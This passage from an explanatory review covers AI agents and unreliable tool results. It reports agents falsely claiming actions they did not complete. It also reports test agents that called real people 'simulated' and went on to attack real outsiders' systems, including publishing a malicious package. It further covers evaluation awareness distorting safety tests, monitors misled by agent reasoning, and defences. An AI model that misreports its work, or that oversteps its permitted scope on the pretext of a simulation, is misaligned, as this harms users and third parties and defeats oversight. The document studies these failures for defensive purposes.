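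The calendar events made the false claim more convincing, because a user who checked the calendar would have found what looked like independent confirmation.

In another run, an agent noted in its reasoning that it could not attach an employee handbook to a welcome email, then sent the email with a sentence saying the handbook was attached. So agents can also leave a problem they noted in their reasoning out of the final text when no tool result is false. Baek and colleagues don't report how often agents made such claims. They read a 10% sample of the transcripts and then searched others for the odd behaviour they had found, which is a good way to find examples but can't give a reliable rate.

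They advise judging a run by the state that the tools observed and by what the agent left behind, such as sent emails, as well as by the agent's own account. That would have exposed the false claim that the booking had been made, since the last snapshot still showed the payment form. But if a router had replaced the snapshot with a forged confirmation page, the observed state would have supported everything the agent told the user. To detect the substitution, a reviewer would need a record that had not passed through the same connection, such as the card statement or the airline's list of bookings.

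Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared agents' reports with their logs on a much larger scale, using 5,851 real sessions between developers and coding agents. They treated the agent's last message in each session as its report. On average, the reports mentioned 9.4% of the actions in the log. When a language model tried to reconstruct the types of action from the report alone, its average F1 score was 0.20, where 1 is a perfect reconstruction.

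The first of these figures mostly reflects how short the reports are. The median session had 59 actions, the median report made four claims, and the method matched each claim to at most one action. Even a perfectly accurate report of that length could be matched to at most about 7% of the actions. A short report can still contain everything the user needs.

One agent reported that all tests had passed, but its log contained only searches through the test files and no command to run them. Another reported pushing its changes to the shared copy of the code, but its log contained no push. A human coder checked 99 claims and found no supporting action in the log for 63 of them. That proportion can't be applied to all reports, because the researchers chose the sample to cover each type of verdict given by a language model, which judged the claims that fixed matching rules could not settle. The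 model agreed with the human coder only 56% of the time and usually erred in the agent's favour, so the researchers drew no conclusion from the overall rate of unsupported claims.

They also found that the further an agent departed from its stated plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead of the log (rank correlation 0.55). Some of this correlation may arise because both measures use the same log, though it held when the researchers controlled for the lengths of the plan, log and report. If the same happens when a blocked or failed tool call forces the change of plan, the report will often leave out the event the user most needs to know about.

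### Do people read the trace?

Many agent programs let the user open a trace, which is a step-by-step display of what the agent did, often with screenshots. A trace could make up for an incomplete answer if people read it carefully, but they mostly seem to use it once they suspect a problem. In a formative study for *When Should Users Check?* (2025), participants typically compared the final screenshot with what they expected and went through the history only if the two didn't match. The most common agent error in that study was a mismatch between the action the agent described and the one it had carried out. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite interviews with 17 developers who likewise described spot checks instead of full reviews.

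Users are unlikely to look closely at a substituted result if it is plausible. A user who expected revenue of about four million dollars would have no reason to open the trace behind a figure of $4,812,300.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) tested whether traces help people find errors. Its three studies each had 12 participants, who used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that operates a web browser. In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once and could watch or correct it as it worked. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Of 12 completed attempts, 10 gave a wrong answer. In six cases, the agent had estimated a ticket price it could not find. Only three of the participants noticed, and none of them reached the correct answer.

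Another task was to order a pizza. One participant also asked for two side dishes, and the log listed three items as added to the cart. The participant read the log and believed it, but the cart in the browser contained only two items. This is a single case, but it shows how a user can check the log and still be misled because the log is wrong.

In the second study, participants judged whether finished answers were correct, using one of three new displays. One was a flowchart of the agent's steps, another explained the answer with links to evidence, and the third listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The full trace was always available.

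| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of steps | 39% | 92% |
| Explanation with citations | 52% | 83% |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% |

With the flowchart, participants missed most of the wrong answers. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. The comparison between displays is weak because each was tested on different tasks and each figure for wrong answers is based on only 23 judgments. The researchers also made the displays by hand and kept the trace's errors. If the agent wrongly stated in the trace that it had met a requirement, the display marked the requirement as met. Any summary built from a trace has this weakness and would pass on a substituted result in the same way.

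The third study tested a display based on the list of requirements and assumptions. Participants found errors 0.65 standard deviations faster than with the original trace. Their accuracy improved by only 0.18 standard deviations, which the researchers did not consider meaningful. When they missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident in the wrong answer than users of the original trace. These estimates are rough because the study had only 12 participants, and a moderate gain in accuracy is still possible. Participants in the first two studies were employees of a large technology firm who already knew about agents, so people with less experience might do worse.

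*From Review to Reuse* (2026) reports a similar limit for diagrams. Participants who reviewed a finished run as a workflow diagram recalled 94% of the agent's major steps on average, significantly more than those who reviewed it as a chat. But the diagram helped more clearly with errors visible in its structure than with others, such as a fictional place in a job applicant's CV that the agent had treated as a real European location. A false revenue figure wouldn't be visible in the structure either, because the diagram would correctly show a query followed by a calculation.

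Showing users evidence for an answer can raise their trust in it even when the evidence doesn't support it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), participants rated their trust in a commercial chatbot's answers, which came with no citations, one or five. Citations increased trust even when they were random. Participants who checked the citations trusted the answers less, but this doesn't prove that checking reduced their trust, since people who already distrusted an answer may have been more likely to check.

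None of these experiments secretly replaced a tool result to see whether people would notice, but it is fairly safe to infer that people would catch a plausible substitute less often than the errors in these studies. The trace would show an appropriate call, a well-formed result and a correct use of it, so a user who checked the process would find it reasonable.

The experiments also don't measure how users' trust changes when they later learn of an error that the agent's report had hidden. One participant in the display study said that an error early in the process would make everything after it unreliable. If many users feel that way, they might reject genuine results after discovering one substituted result.

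## What happens when an agent suspects that its results are simulated?

The agents in the experiments so far often mistook false results for real ones, but an agent can also mistake real results for fabricated ones. Suppose an agent that handles refunds decides that the payment service is a mock-up. It may issue a $5,000 refund as a test and send real money to a customer. Like an agent that trusts a simulation, it has a false belief, but it may also see no reason to be careful because it thinks its actions can't hurt anyone.

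Researchers use *simulation awareness* for a model's statements that its environment or tool results are simulated, and *evaluation awareness* for its statements that someone is testing it. Both terms are slightly misleading because they also cover false statements. A model can be right that it is being tested but wrong that its environment is simulated. For example, a model tested on the real internet might infer that the people it meets there are part of the test.

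### Why suspicion can distort a test in either direction

Many safety tests check whether an agent would do something harmful if it had the chance, such as attacking a company unrelated to its task. Testers can't responsibly give it a real chance, so they often use simulated tools.

If an agent suspects that its results are simulated, the measured rate of bad behaviour may be too low or too high. The agent may behave better than usual if it thinks somebody is checking its conduct, or worse if it thinks its target is imaginary, because attacking an imaginary company harms nobody.

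*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) found some evidence that suspicion of being in a simulation is associated with caution. It tests six models as robot controllers in eleven laboratory and household tasks. Each instruction sounds harmless, but something in the scene makes it dangerous. For example, an operator asks the robot to empty leftovers into a waste beaker, but one of the leftovers is bleach and the beaker holds acid. The settings range from a chat question about an imagined robot to step-by-step control of a simulated arm.

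In early versions, models often suspected a test when they met a hazard right away, so Alt placed one or two ordinary tasks before the hazard. Among the hazardous episodes with visible reasoning, models still seemed to suspect a test in 19% of those that called for a single answer and 6% of those with step-by-step control. Most of these episodes came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

Each of the three open-weight models took the dangerous action less often in episodes where it had such suspicions than in episodes where it did not (24% against 39% for DeepSeek). Part of this difference may come from the setting. Models suspected a test more often when they gave a single answer than when they had step-by-step control, and across all six models, unsafe actions were also less common in the single-answer setting (21% of episodes against 43%). Suspicion and safety could therefore be correlated even if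 neither affected the other.

Alt doesn't find that suspecting a simulation systematically decides the outcome. In one episode, DeepSeek recognised that pouring bleach into hydrochloric acid would release chlorine gas. It also wrote that it was in a simulated test, where the correct response might be to refuse, but then reasoned that the test "probably wants the pour done" and poured the bleach.

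In at least one run in *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (Slocum, Palan and colleagues, 2026), suspicion led to worse behaviour. The study recreated parts of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, decided that its task was an artificial test of capability, which encouraged it to try methods outside its permitted scope. But the researchers don't consider such suspicions the main cause of the behaviour they saw. During the original incident, OpenAI's agents had correctly recognised a public benchmark, but the systems they broke into were real.

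### One hundred invented scenarios

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, encountered both kinds of distortion in a larger study. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 scenarios based on capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. Each scenario named a permitted target and began with a compaction summary of earlier failed attempts. Another model, Claude Opus 5, invented the tool results. The researchers measured how often the agent attacked someone unconnected with the exercise.

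| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Stated that its tool results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | under 10% |

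The last column for Mythos 5 and Opus 5 comes from a separate 100 runs of each model, for which the researchers had the full reasoning.

Astra was right when it called its results fabricated, since another model had invented everything it read. That makes its 32% attack rate hard to interpret. Only 11% of its runs contained no such statement, so at least about two thirds of its attacks must have come in runs where it made one at some point. Järviniemi and colleagues accept that Astra might behave differently with real internet access, but point out that its attacks broke the rules of the exercise in any case.

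Astra doesn't seem to have fully decided whether its results were simulated. In 99% of the runs in which it attacked, its reasoning also mentioned possible harm in the real world. Its conclusion may have changed during a run, or it may have judged some of the results to be real.

The models with figures under 10% may still have suspected a simulation, because a model can believe that a tool really ran and still think that it reached a copy of GitHub. Most of the models considered in a majority of runs whether internet services such as GitHub were simulated, though all except Astra stated more often that the services were real than that they were simulated. The reasoning didn't always make clear whether a model doubted the tool or the service.

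The low attack rates of the newer Anthropic models have the opposite problem, because the study can't show whether these models behaved better due to improved training or because they recognised the test. They were much more likely than the older models to notice that they were being tested. Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs that it might be taking a test of its alignment, meaning whether it acts as its developers intend. When researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, however, it identified such a test in 45% of its answers.

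When they held back from attacking, Opus 5, Opus 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and the two newer OpenAI models mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or against the rules. Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, so GPT-5.5's rate of 0% might rise if attacking became easier.

### A real maintainer called a "persona"

AISI built these scenarios after an incident in which a model made the reverse mistake. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute was testing agents under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters turned off. On 28 July 2026, its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems.

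During a capture-the-flag exercise, one of the agents, running on Anthropic's Mythos 5, found an unrelated software project on GitHub and tried to get malicious code into it. The project's maintainer was a real person, but the model called the maintainer a "persona" and treated the project as part of the challenge. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

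When the harness compacted the long transcript, the agent repeated the mistake in its summary, using words such as "persona" and "sim" for real people and real parts of the environment. It then continued from that summary, where it had stated its guess as fact.

The summary's wording can't be the whole explanation, though. In their experiments on the incident, Järviniemi and colleagues replaced the misleading words with neutral ones, such as "people" instead of "personas", and Mythos 5 still continued its attack. They made this change in every experiment, so their results don't show how much the original wording contributed.

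### What happened when researchers corrected the summary

The researchers then tested how much evidence it would take to stop the model. They took the summary from just before a key step in the attack and made up to 16 clarifying edits. In some, they stated outright that the maintainer was outside the exercise or that the plan would affect real people. In others, they removed details that Mythos 5 had cited as signs of a simulation.

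The researchers ran the model 25 times with each of nine versions of the summary, which contained 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 16 clarifications. Each run could last up to 50 turns, with invented tool results and no internet connection. Separately, they gave the model the same summaries and asked it directly about the maintainer and the rules.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and break the rules. But its conduct didn't change, and even with all 16 clarifications it continued the attack in all 25 runs. The researchers then added a section stating that the accounts belonged to real outsiders and that the agent must not attack them. Mythos 5 still continued the attack in three of 25 runs.

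"Continued" includes preparing an attack as well as attempting or completing one. The corrected summary still contained a ranked list of next steps for the attack, so the model received its old plan and the objections to it in the same document. The researchers note that instructions about scope would normally come from the user or the system prompt, and that a model might give those more weight. Even so, a careful agent that read this summary would stop to resolve the contradiction before acting against anyone.

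Mythos 5 was the most extreme case, but six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack under conditions in which they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. The seventh, Opus 5.5, did not attack. The result depends partly on the question. When the models were asked simply whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

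The researchers suggest that Mythos 5's safety training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they don't know enough about its training to check. Depending on the model, between 11% and 57% of the runs where models attacked contained any explicit reasoning about harm. Many models may not have raised the question that the researchers asked them in the interviews.

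SayDo shows that flagging a danger doesn't always stop a model from acting unsafely. Alt found that models had flagged the danger before acting in 73% of unsafe episodes. Asking an agent whether an action is harmful therefore tests whether it can recognise the harm, which is a poor guide to whether it will avoid the action.

### Fifteen bad arguments

When researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, the models often argued that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues collected 15 types of argument that they judged clearly invalid and counted how often each appeared. The table gives six of these types and their frequencies.

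| Argument that the maintainer was simulated | Frequency | Why it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The project contains a file of instructions for Claude | 90% | Many human programmers use Claude as a coding assistant |
| The maintainer's profile mentions AI coding tools | 83% | Many human programmers say this publicly |
| The profile or project page invites contributions | 49% | So do many real projects |
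| The exercise must have a solution | 34% | It assumes that the attack was the intended solution |
| A real exercise would never allow an attack on an outsider | 17% | It assumes that the exercise allowed this one |
| The date is 2026 | 12% | It really was 2026 |

A piece of evidence *E* supports a simulation only if it is more likely in a simulation than in reality. In terms of odds,

P(simulated | *E*) / P(real | *E*) = [P(simulated) / P(real)] × [P(*E* | simulated) / P(*E* | real)]

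In July 2026, a real computer with a working clock would almost certainly show a date in 2026. The last ratio therefore can't be much above 1, and the date gives almost no support to a simulation. Mythos 5 had been in use since June 2026. Its training data presumably ended earlier, which would explain why it mistook the date for a future one.

Another argument, which appeared in about 1% of responses, was that agreement among several independent services on dates in 2026 was a sign of an unusually thorough simulation. But contradictions between the services would also have suggested a simulation, so no comparison of their dates could have counted against one.

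The researchers describe Mythos 5's behaviour as a form of "motivated reasoning", in which the conclusion that would let the model continue its task influences how it reads the evidence. They give two main reasons. First, Mythos 5 used invalid arguments more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so lack of ability doesn't explain them. Second, every clearly invalid argument the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

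The second reason is weaker than it looks. Because the maintainer was real, there were plenty of good arguments for that conclusion and mostly bad ones against it. A model that had honestly become stuck on its first guess would also produce bad arguments in only one direction.

A follow-up test gives better evidence because it tracked the same attack over time. As Mythos 5 continued, it stated more often that the maintainer was simulated, even though its summary contained all 16 clarifications. Opus 5 reviewed the tool results from the 25 runs without seeing Mythos 5's reasoning. It judged that the results counted against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs, supported one in a single run, and did neither in six. So Mythos 5 became more certain even though the evidence mostly counted against its claim. The invented tool results don't seem to explain this, since Mythos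 5 considered in only 9% of runs that they might be simulated.

The experiments still can't establish that "motivated" is the right word. Most of the evidence consists of the model's reasoning and its answers to questions, which may not reflect what caused its actions. The researchers suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish a task, but they call their evidence for this relatively indirect. They also studied only cybersecurity exercises and ran their follow-up experiments in simulations.

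### What Anthropic found in its own incidents

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four similar incidents from its own cybersecurity tests and reached much the same view of Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), AISI had given its agent internet access on purpose, whereas Anthropic's agents had it because of a misconfiguration. Anthropic's prompts told the models that they had no internet access, so they had a better excuse for believing they were in a simulation.

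Anthropic had already reported three of the incidents in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It then attributed them mainly to operational failures, because the models had regularly called the internet a simulation in their reasoning. It now says it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed based only on what the model wrote.

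In the most serious case, Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic later showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from that run in isolation. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the original run, the model had clearly labelled new evidence as real in only three of its actions, about 1%. It described the results as part of the simulation in 72% of its actions and didn't address whether they were real in the rest.

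Some of this gap is reasonable. The copies had to answer a direct question, while the original model only volunteered its views. The original model had also read that it was in an exercise without internet access, which should make anyone slower to accept signs of a real network. But it kept its view for hundreds of actions while contrary evidence accumulated, and it never systematically tested whether the network was real.

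Anthropic also replayed parts of the run with altered evidence. When it added stronger signs of a real network just before the model committed to publishing the package, the share of runs in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its permitted environment stayed at about 45%. When a single line stated outright that the server was live on the public internet, the model did not publish by the original route, but in 22% of those runs it began to look for a simulated way to publish instead.

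In another exchange, the model estimated a 5% chance that its target was real. When the researchers asked why it was continuing, it lowered its estimate to 1 or 2%. Even the lower estimate doesn't justify the attack. At 5%, going ahead makes sense only if the harm to a real target is less than 19 times (0.95 / 0.05) the benefit of succeeding against a simulated one. At 1%, the limit is 99 times. Breaking into a stranger's systems is surely more than 99 times as bad as failing a practice exercise.

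Reminders of the rules worked, but their effect faded quickly. The model stopped 90% of the time when a message restating the permitted scope was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when the same message came three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects that the model tends to continue what it has recently been doing, which would also fit the growing certainty that AISI observed.

Anthropic's interpretability tools, which try to describe what a model's activations represent, gave weaker evidence. In 19% of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 explicitly called the environment simulated in its reasoning, one tool produced a description suggesting that the environment was real. The tool's descriptions can be fabricated, and Anthropic doesn't treat the result as decisive.

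The other incidents show that different mistakes about reality can lead to the same harm. An internal research model tested whether its internet connection was real and wrongly concluded that it was in a sealed copy of the internet. It attacked outside systems and stopped only when it recognised the name of a real company. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs, so the original outcome may have been lucky. Opus 4.7 correctly recognised that its target was a real company but attacked anyway, because the company had the same name as the fictional target and the model assumed the company was part of the exercise.

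An agent's false belief that it is in a simulation can also mislead the software that monitors it. In Anthropic's tests, monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated and the actions as harmless. Newer monitors that can block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour.

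Anthropic then built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise in which the only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. The two newer models had attacked in at most 1% of runs in AISI's 100 scenarios, so those low rates don't carry over to every exercise. But in Anthropic's version, these two models acted harmfully only after stating that the environment was simulated, which this time was true. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying the 30% figure to real systems.

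### How often this happens in ordinary work

A model has unusually good reason to suspect a simulation in cybersecurity exercises, since many of them are simulated. Statements of this suspicion seem to be rare in ordinary work. Järviniemi and colleagues report that OpenAI found simulation awareness in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic. The figure comes from the GPT-6.1 Sol addendum to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra system card, in a section on simulating internal traffic from the coding agent Codex.

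Most of these statements were presumably wrong, though some may have been right, since programmers often run code against mock services. When simulations are rare, even a low rate of false claims makes such statements unreliable. Suppose a model calls its environment simulated in 24% of simulated runs and 0.76% of genuine ones, and that 100 of 10,000 runs are simulated. It would then make the claim in 24 simulated runs and about 75 genuine ones, so about three quarters of its claims would be false. The two rates come from different models and measure slightly different things, but the example shows why a monitor shouldn't accept such a claim as an excuse.

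These suspicions are rare in ordinary traffic, which also suggests that tests could be improved by building them from real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. Researchers take real conversations with an earlier model, remove identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next response. They count how often the new model misbehaves and, after release, compare this forecast with real traffic.

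The paper analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases. Because the users' messages were real, the new model had few clues that it was in a test. Its rate of evaluation awareness was similar to that in real traffic and far below that in traditional tests.

The method's forecasts were also fairly good. Among misbehaviours whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. But its largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for a behaviour that OpenAI calls calculator hacking, a way of gaming the rewards used in training. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 35.2.

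To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 respond again to conversations from its own release. Any difference from the real rate then had to come from the test environment, not a change in what users asked. The environment caused most of the largest errors, and the researchers say poorly reproduced tools may be one reason. They estimate that the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 with a perfect environment.

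These forecasts cover ordinary chat and exclude Codex. For agents that depend heavily on tools, the researchers also had to simulate the tools, and they describe the results as promising. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra reports a simulation with more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The card also warns that evaluation awareness limits what its alignment tests can show.

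Replaying ordinary traffic would probably not have revealed what Mythos 5 did to the maintainer. Few ordinary conversations give an agent a hacking exercise it can't solve. The ChatGPT forecasts also regenerate only one response at a time, whereas Mythos 5 became more certain over many of its own turns.

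## Can agents be made to check what their tools return?

Telling an agent to distrust its tools is risky because agents can also go wrong by doubting genuine results, as Mythos 5 did. A remedy has to make agents adopt fewer false results without making them less accurate when the tools work. Researchers have tried prompts, labels, training, changes to the model's activations, and supervision by a second model. Most of these helped a little, but several hurt performance when the tools were working.

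### Instructions in the prompt

Yang and colleagues added one of three instructions to the prompts of six models. "Compare" told the agent to find the claim its answer depended on and compare the tool's result with what it already knew. "Verify" told the agent to run one substantially different check, but only when a result conflicted with its knowledge or the task. "Disclose" told the agent to describe any conflict to the user and say which claim it had used.

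The table shows how often the agents adopted plausible false results and how accurate they were with correct results.

| Instruction | Search: adoption | Search: accuracy | Summaries: adoption | Summaries: accuracy | Code: adoption | Code: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 94.2% | 39.0% | 68.1% | 40.2% | 99.8% |
| Compare | 67.6% | 90.9% | 29.3% | 63.7% | 31.2% | 100.0% |
| Verify | 70.0% | 94.2% | 35.2% | 69.9% | 30.4% | 99.9% |
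| Disclose | 72.0% | 93.3% | 38.0% | 66.4% | 38.6% | 99.9% |

Yang and colleagues recommend starting with the Verify instruction because it made agents adopt fewer false results from all three tools and barely reduced accuracy. However, agents given this instruction still adopted 70% of the false search results.

The search figures slightly overstate how well the instructions worked, because the agents didn't receive false answers to the same questions each time. GPT-5.4-mini's adoption rate fell from 72.0% to 56.1% with Compare, but on questions where the model received the false answer both with and without the instruction, the rate fell only from 70.2% to 67.1%. On questions matched this way, Compare lowered adoption in search across the six models by 5.3 points, Verify by 4.0 and Disclose by 2.9.

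Almost all of Compare's loss of search accuracy came from Qwen3-30B, which fell from 90.7% to 71.5%. The other five models changed by an average of 0.1 points. With Compare, Qwen received the planted false answer on only about half of the questions, down from about 90%, so it may often have answered from memory without searching. The loss in summaries was spread across more models.

Compare worked best when the model had some knowledge to compare with. In search, it lowered adoption from 72.6% to 60.0% for facts that never change, but only from 80.3% to 76.0% for fast-changing ones. For summaries of novels, adoption fell from 33.0% to 11.4%, but accuracy with correct summaries also fell, from 60.0% to 49.5%.

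The search test was especially difficult for Verify because the researchers had also altered the results of follow-up searches. The instruction would probably help more if agents had a reliable second source, but not all of the gain would be due to the instruction. Tao and Yin found that after a single corrupted result, a second attempt helped their agents even without an instruction to check.

The figures for Disclose don't measure how well it achieves its main purpose. An answer that gives the false value with a clear warning still counts as adoption, although the user is much better off with the warning.

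Telling agents to be honest has a similar limit. Kaynar and colleagues told agents to report unavailable data and never invent a value. Fabricated answers fell from 17.3% to 13.7% of runs, and correct answers barely changed. With partial data, however, fabricated answers went from 38% to 40%, because an agent that treats its data as complete has nothing to report as missing.

### Labels on the results

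A tool's provider could state how reliable each result is. Yang and colleagues attached a source or a reliability rating to the false search results and told the six models to take it into account. The models still adopted the false results 70.3% of the time when the rating was "Low", compared with 75.4% without a label and 74.9% when it was "High". With numerical ratings, the adoption rate was 71.5% at a reliability of 0.10 and 73.7% at 0.95.

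The named source made little difference. Adoption was 72.2% with a Reuters label and 71.1% with an X label. Without the instruction to consider the labels, no label had a statistically significant effect on average.

These labels also depend on someone already knowing which results are bad. A search provider might rate an anonymous web page as unreliable, but a router that alters a result can label it "High". The researchers labelled only false results, so the test doesn't show how much accuracy an agent would lose if a provider wrongly rated a correct result "Low".

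### Training and steering

Yang and colleagues also trained three models to resist false search results, using common methods:

- Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example runs. One version used 194 successful runs with correct results, and another added 64 in which the agent had resisted a false one.
- Preference training shows the model two responses to the same false result and trains it to favour the one that resists. It used 327 pairs.
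- Reward-based training lets the model produce its own answers and rewards the correct ones, here with both correct and false search results.

The table gives the changes in percentage points. A good method would have a negative number for adoption and a number near zero for accuracy with correct results.

| Method | Qwen3-30B: adoption | Qwen3-30B: accuracy | GPT-OSS-20B: adoption | GPT-OSS-20B: accuracy | Gemma-4-31B: adoption | Gemma-4-31B: accuracy |
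|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, correct results only | −1.2 | −1.2 | +12.1 | −11.0 | −6.1 | −7.2 |
| Fine-tuning, with resisted results | −4.5 | −2.2 | +9.7 | −8.9 | +4.4 | −3.6 |
| Preference training | −4.8 | −1.7 | −1.4 | −0.7 | −1.1 | −0.2 |
| Reward-based training | −2.5 | −0.7 | +2.4 | +0.2 | +0.8 | 0.0 |

Only preference training lowered adoption in all three models, and two of its three reductions could be due to chance. Fine-tuning made GPT-OSS-20B worse in both respects, possibly because Qwen had written all the examples, so the other two models were learning to imitate a different model.

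A fifth method, which trained Gemma-4-12B to bring its own answers closer to a teacher model's, did the most damage. Accuracy with correct results fell from 93.1% to between 58.6% and 73.0%, and adoption rose slightly. These training runs were small, so they don't rule out that a model developer could do better with far more examples.

Steering changes the model's activations while it writes, without retraining it. The probes had shown that activations differ after true and false results. Yang and colleagues took the average difference and added it to the activations at various strengths, hoping to make the model treat a result as suspect. The table shows some of their results on 100 arithmetic problems.

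| Model | Strength | Accuracy, correct results | Adoption, false results | Accuracy, false results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 0 | 100% | 58% | 23% |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.25 | 100% | 45% | 29% |
| Qwen3-30B | 1 | 10% | 3% | 2% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0 | 100% | 28% | 17% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.25 | 99% | 25% | 7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 1 | 24% | 23% | 10% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0 | 100% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.25 | 99% | 42% | 29% |
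| GPT-OSS-20B | 1 | 87% | 31% | 27% |

Weak steering helped Qwen with no measured drawback. Under full-strength steering, Qwen adopted almost no false results, but it was also nearly useless when the results were correct.

The direction doesn't seem to work as a simple control for distrust. Steering Gemma the opposite way, at a strength of −0.5, left adoption almost unchanged but raised its accuracy with false results from 17% to 36%. When Qwen was steered the opposite way at full strength, its adoption also fell, to 27%, and it gave no correct answers.

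### What is left after a rejection

An agent that learns to reject bad results still needs something else to base its answer on. Zhang and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried two simple repairs on agents that searched Wikipedia for facts.

One fix was to warn agents in the prompt that tool results might be unreliable. This raised F1 scores by 1.4 to 5.7 points, a small gain compared with the damage from persistent misleading results.

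The other repair ran every query twice and divided the number of words the two results shared by the number of distinct words in the two combined. If this ratio was at least 0.5, the agent received the result. Otherwise, it received a message that there were no results. With Qwen2.5-7B, no corrupted result passed this filter. But the filter's effect on the agents' F1 scores depended on the model.

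| Share of results corrupted | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | +0.5 | −1.7 |
| 50% | +3.6 | −3.3 |
| 70% | +5.9 | −4.8 |

A rough calculation explains the difference. Let *g* be the agent's score with good evidence, *b* its score with no evidence and *m* its score with misleading evidence. Rejecting a bad result gains *b* − *m*, and rejecting a good one loses *g* − *b*. If a share *c* of results is bad, the filter rejects all of those. It also rejects a good result whenever the second copy is bad, which happens with probability *c*. The expected change in score is

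*c*(*b* − *m*) − *c*(1 − *c*)(*g* − *b*)

With Qwen's scores from the earlier test (44.8, 22.3 and 4.7) and half of the results corrupted, the formula predicts a gain of 3.2 points, close to the 3.6 that Zhang and colleagues measured. Llama scored only 2.9 without evidence, so it gained almost nothing by rejecting a bad result and lost a lot by rejecting a good one. The formula correctly predicts a loss for Llama, but of 7.7 points rather than the measured 3.3. The formula assumes each task depends on a single result, so close agreement would be partly luck.

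The same pattern appeared within one model, Qwen, which could answer 73 of the 300 questions without any tool. With 70% of results corrupted, the filter raised its success rate on those questions by 27.4 points and lowered it by 1.3 points on the rest. Zhang and colleagues call this evidence directional because the results did not consistently meet the statistical threshold they had set in advance.

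The model has no reliable answer of its own for a company's private revenue. If it rejects the figure, the best it can do is find another source or report that it has no reliable answer.

The filter also works only if errors vary from one query to the next. If a cache returned the same outdated total twice, the filter would accept it. The filter might also reject genuine results from a website that changed between queries.

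### A second model as monitor

The monitor that Kaynar and colleagues built uses a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was stronger than any of the agents it supervised. Once an error has appeared in a run, the monitor reviews every later step and can send the agent advice up to five times, for example to stop repeating a call that will never succeed. It also checks the final answer:

1. Code extracts the main values in the answer and looks for them in the tools' outputs. If none of them appears there, the monitor objects.
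2. If the answer contains no value to check, the monitor asks the agent to restate it.
3. If the task asks for a sum, an average or a count, code recalculates it from the rows the agent retrieved. This happens before any objection under the first check, because a correct total may not appear in any single output.
4. In the remaining cases, the second model checks whether the agent has answered a different question.

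An objection doesn't block the answer for good, since the agent can revise it once and submit it again.

Using code matters because code can at least establish whether a number came from a tool. An early version instead asked a model whether the answer was fabricated, and the model, which couldn't verify the values, rejected 39 correct answers and 46 wrong ones. However, the first check flags an answer only if none of its main values appears in the tool outputs, so an answer with one genuine figure and one invented figure can pass.

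In runs with deliberately introduced faults, the monitor raised the share of correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3% and lowered the share of fabricated ones from 17.3% to 10.8%. The two Llama agents improved most, and the smaller one went from 19% to 39% correct. Claude Haiku 4.5 fabricated less often, but its share of correct answers fell by 5.7 percentage points. The checking code also handled some tasks incorrectly, such as those that asked for a converted total, and rejected correct answers to them.

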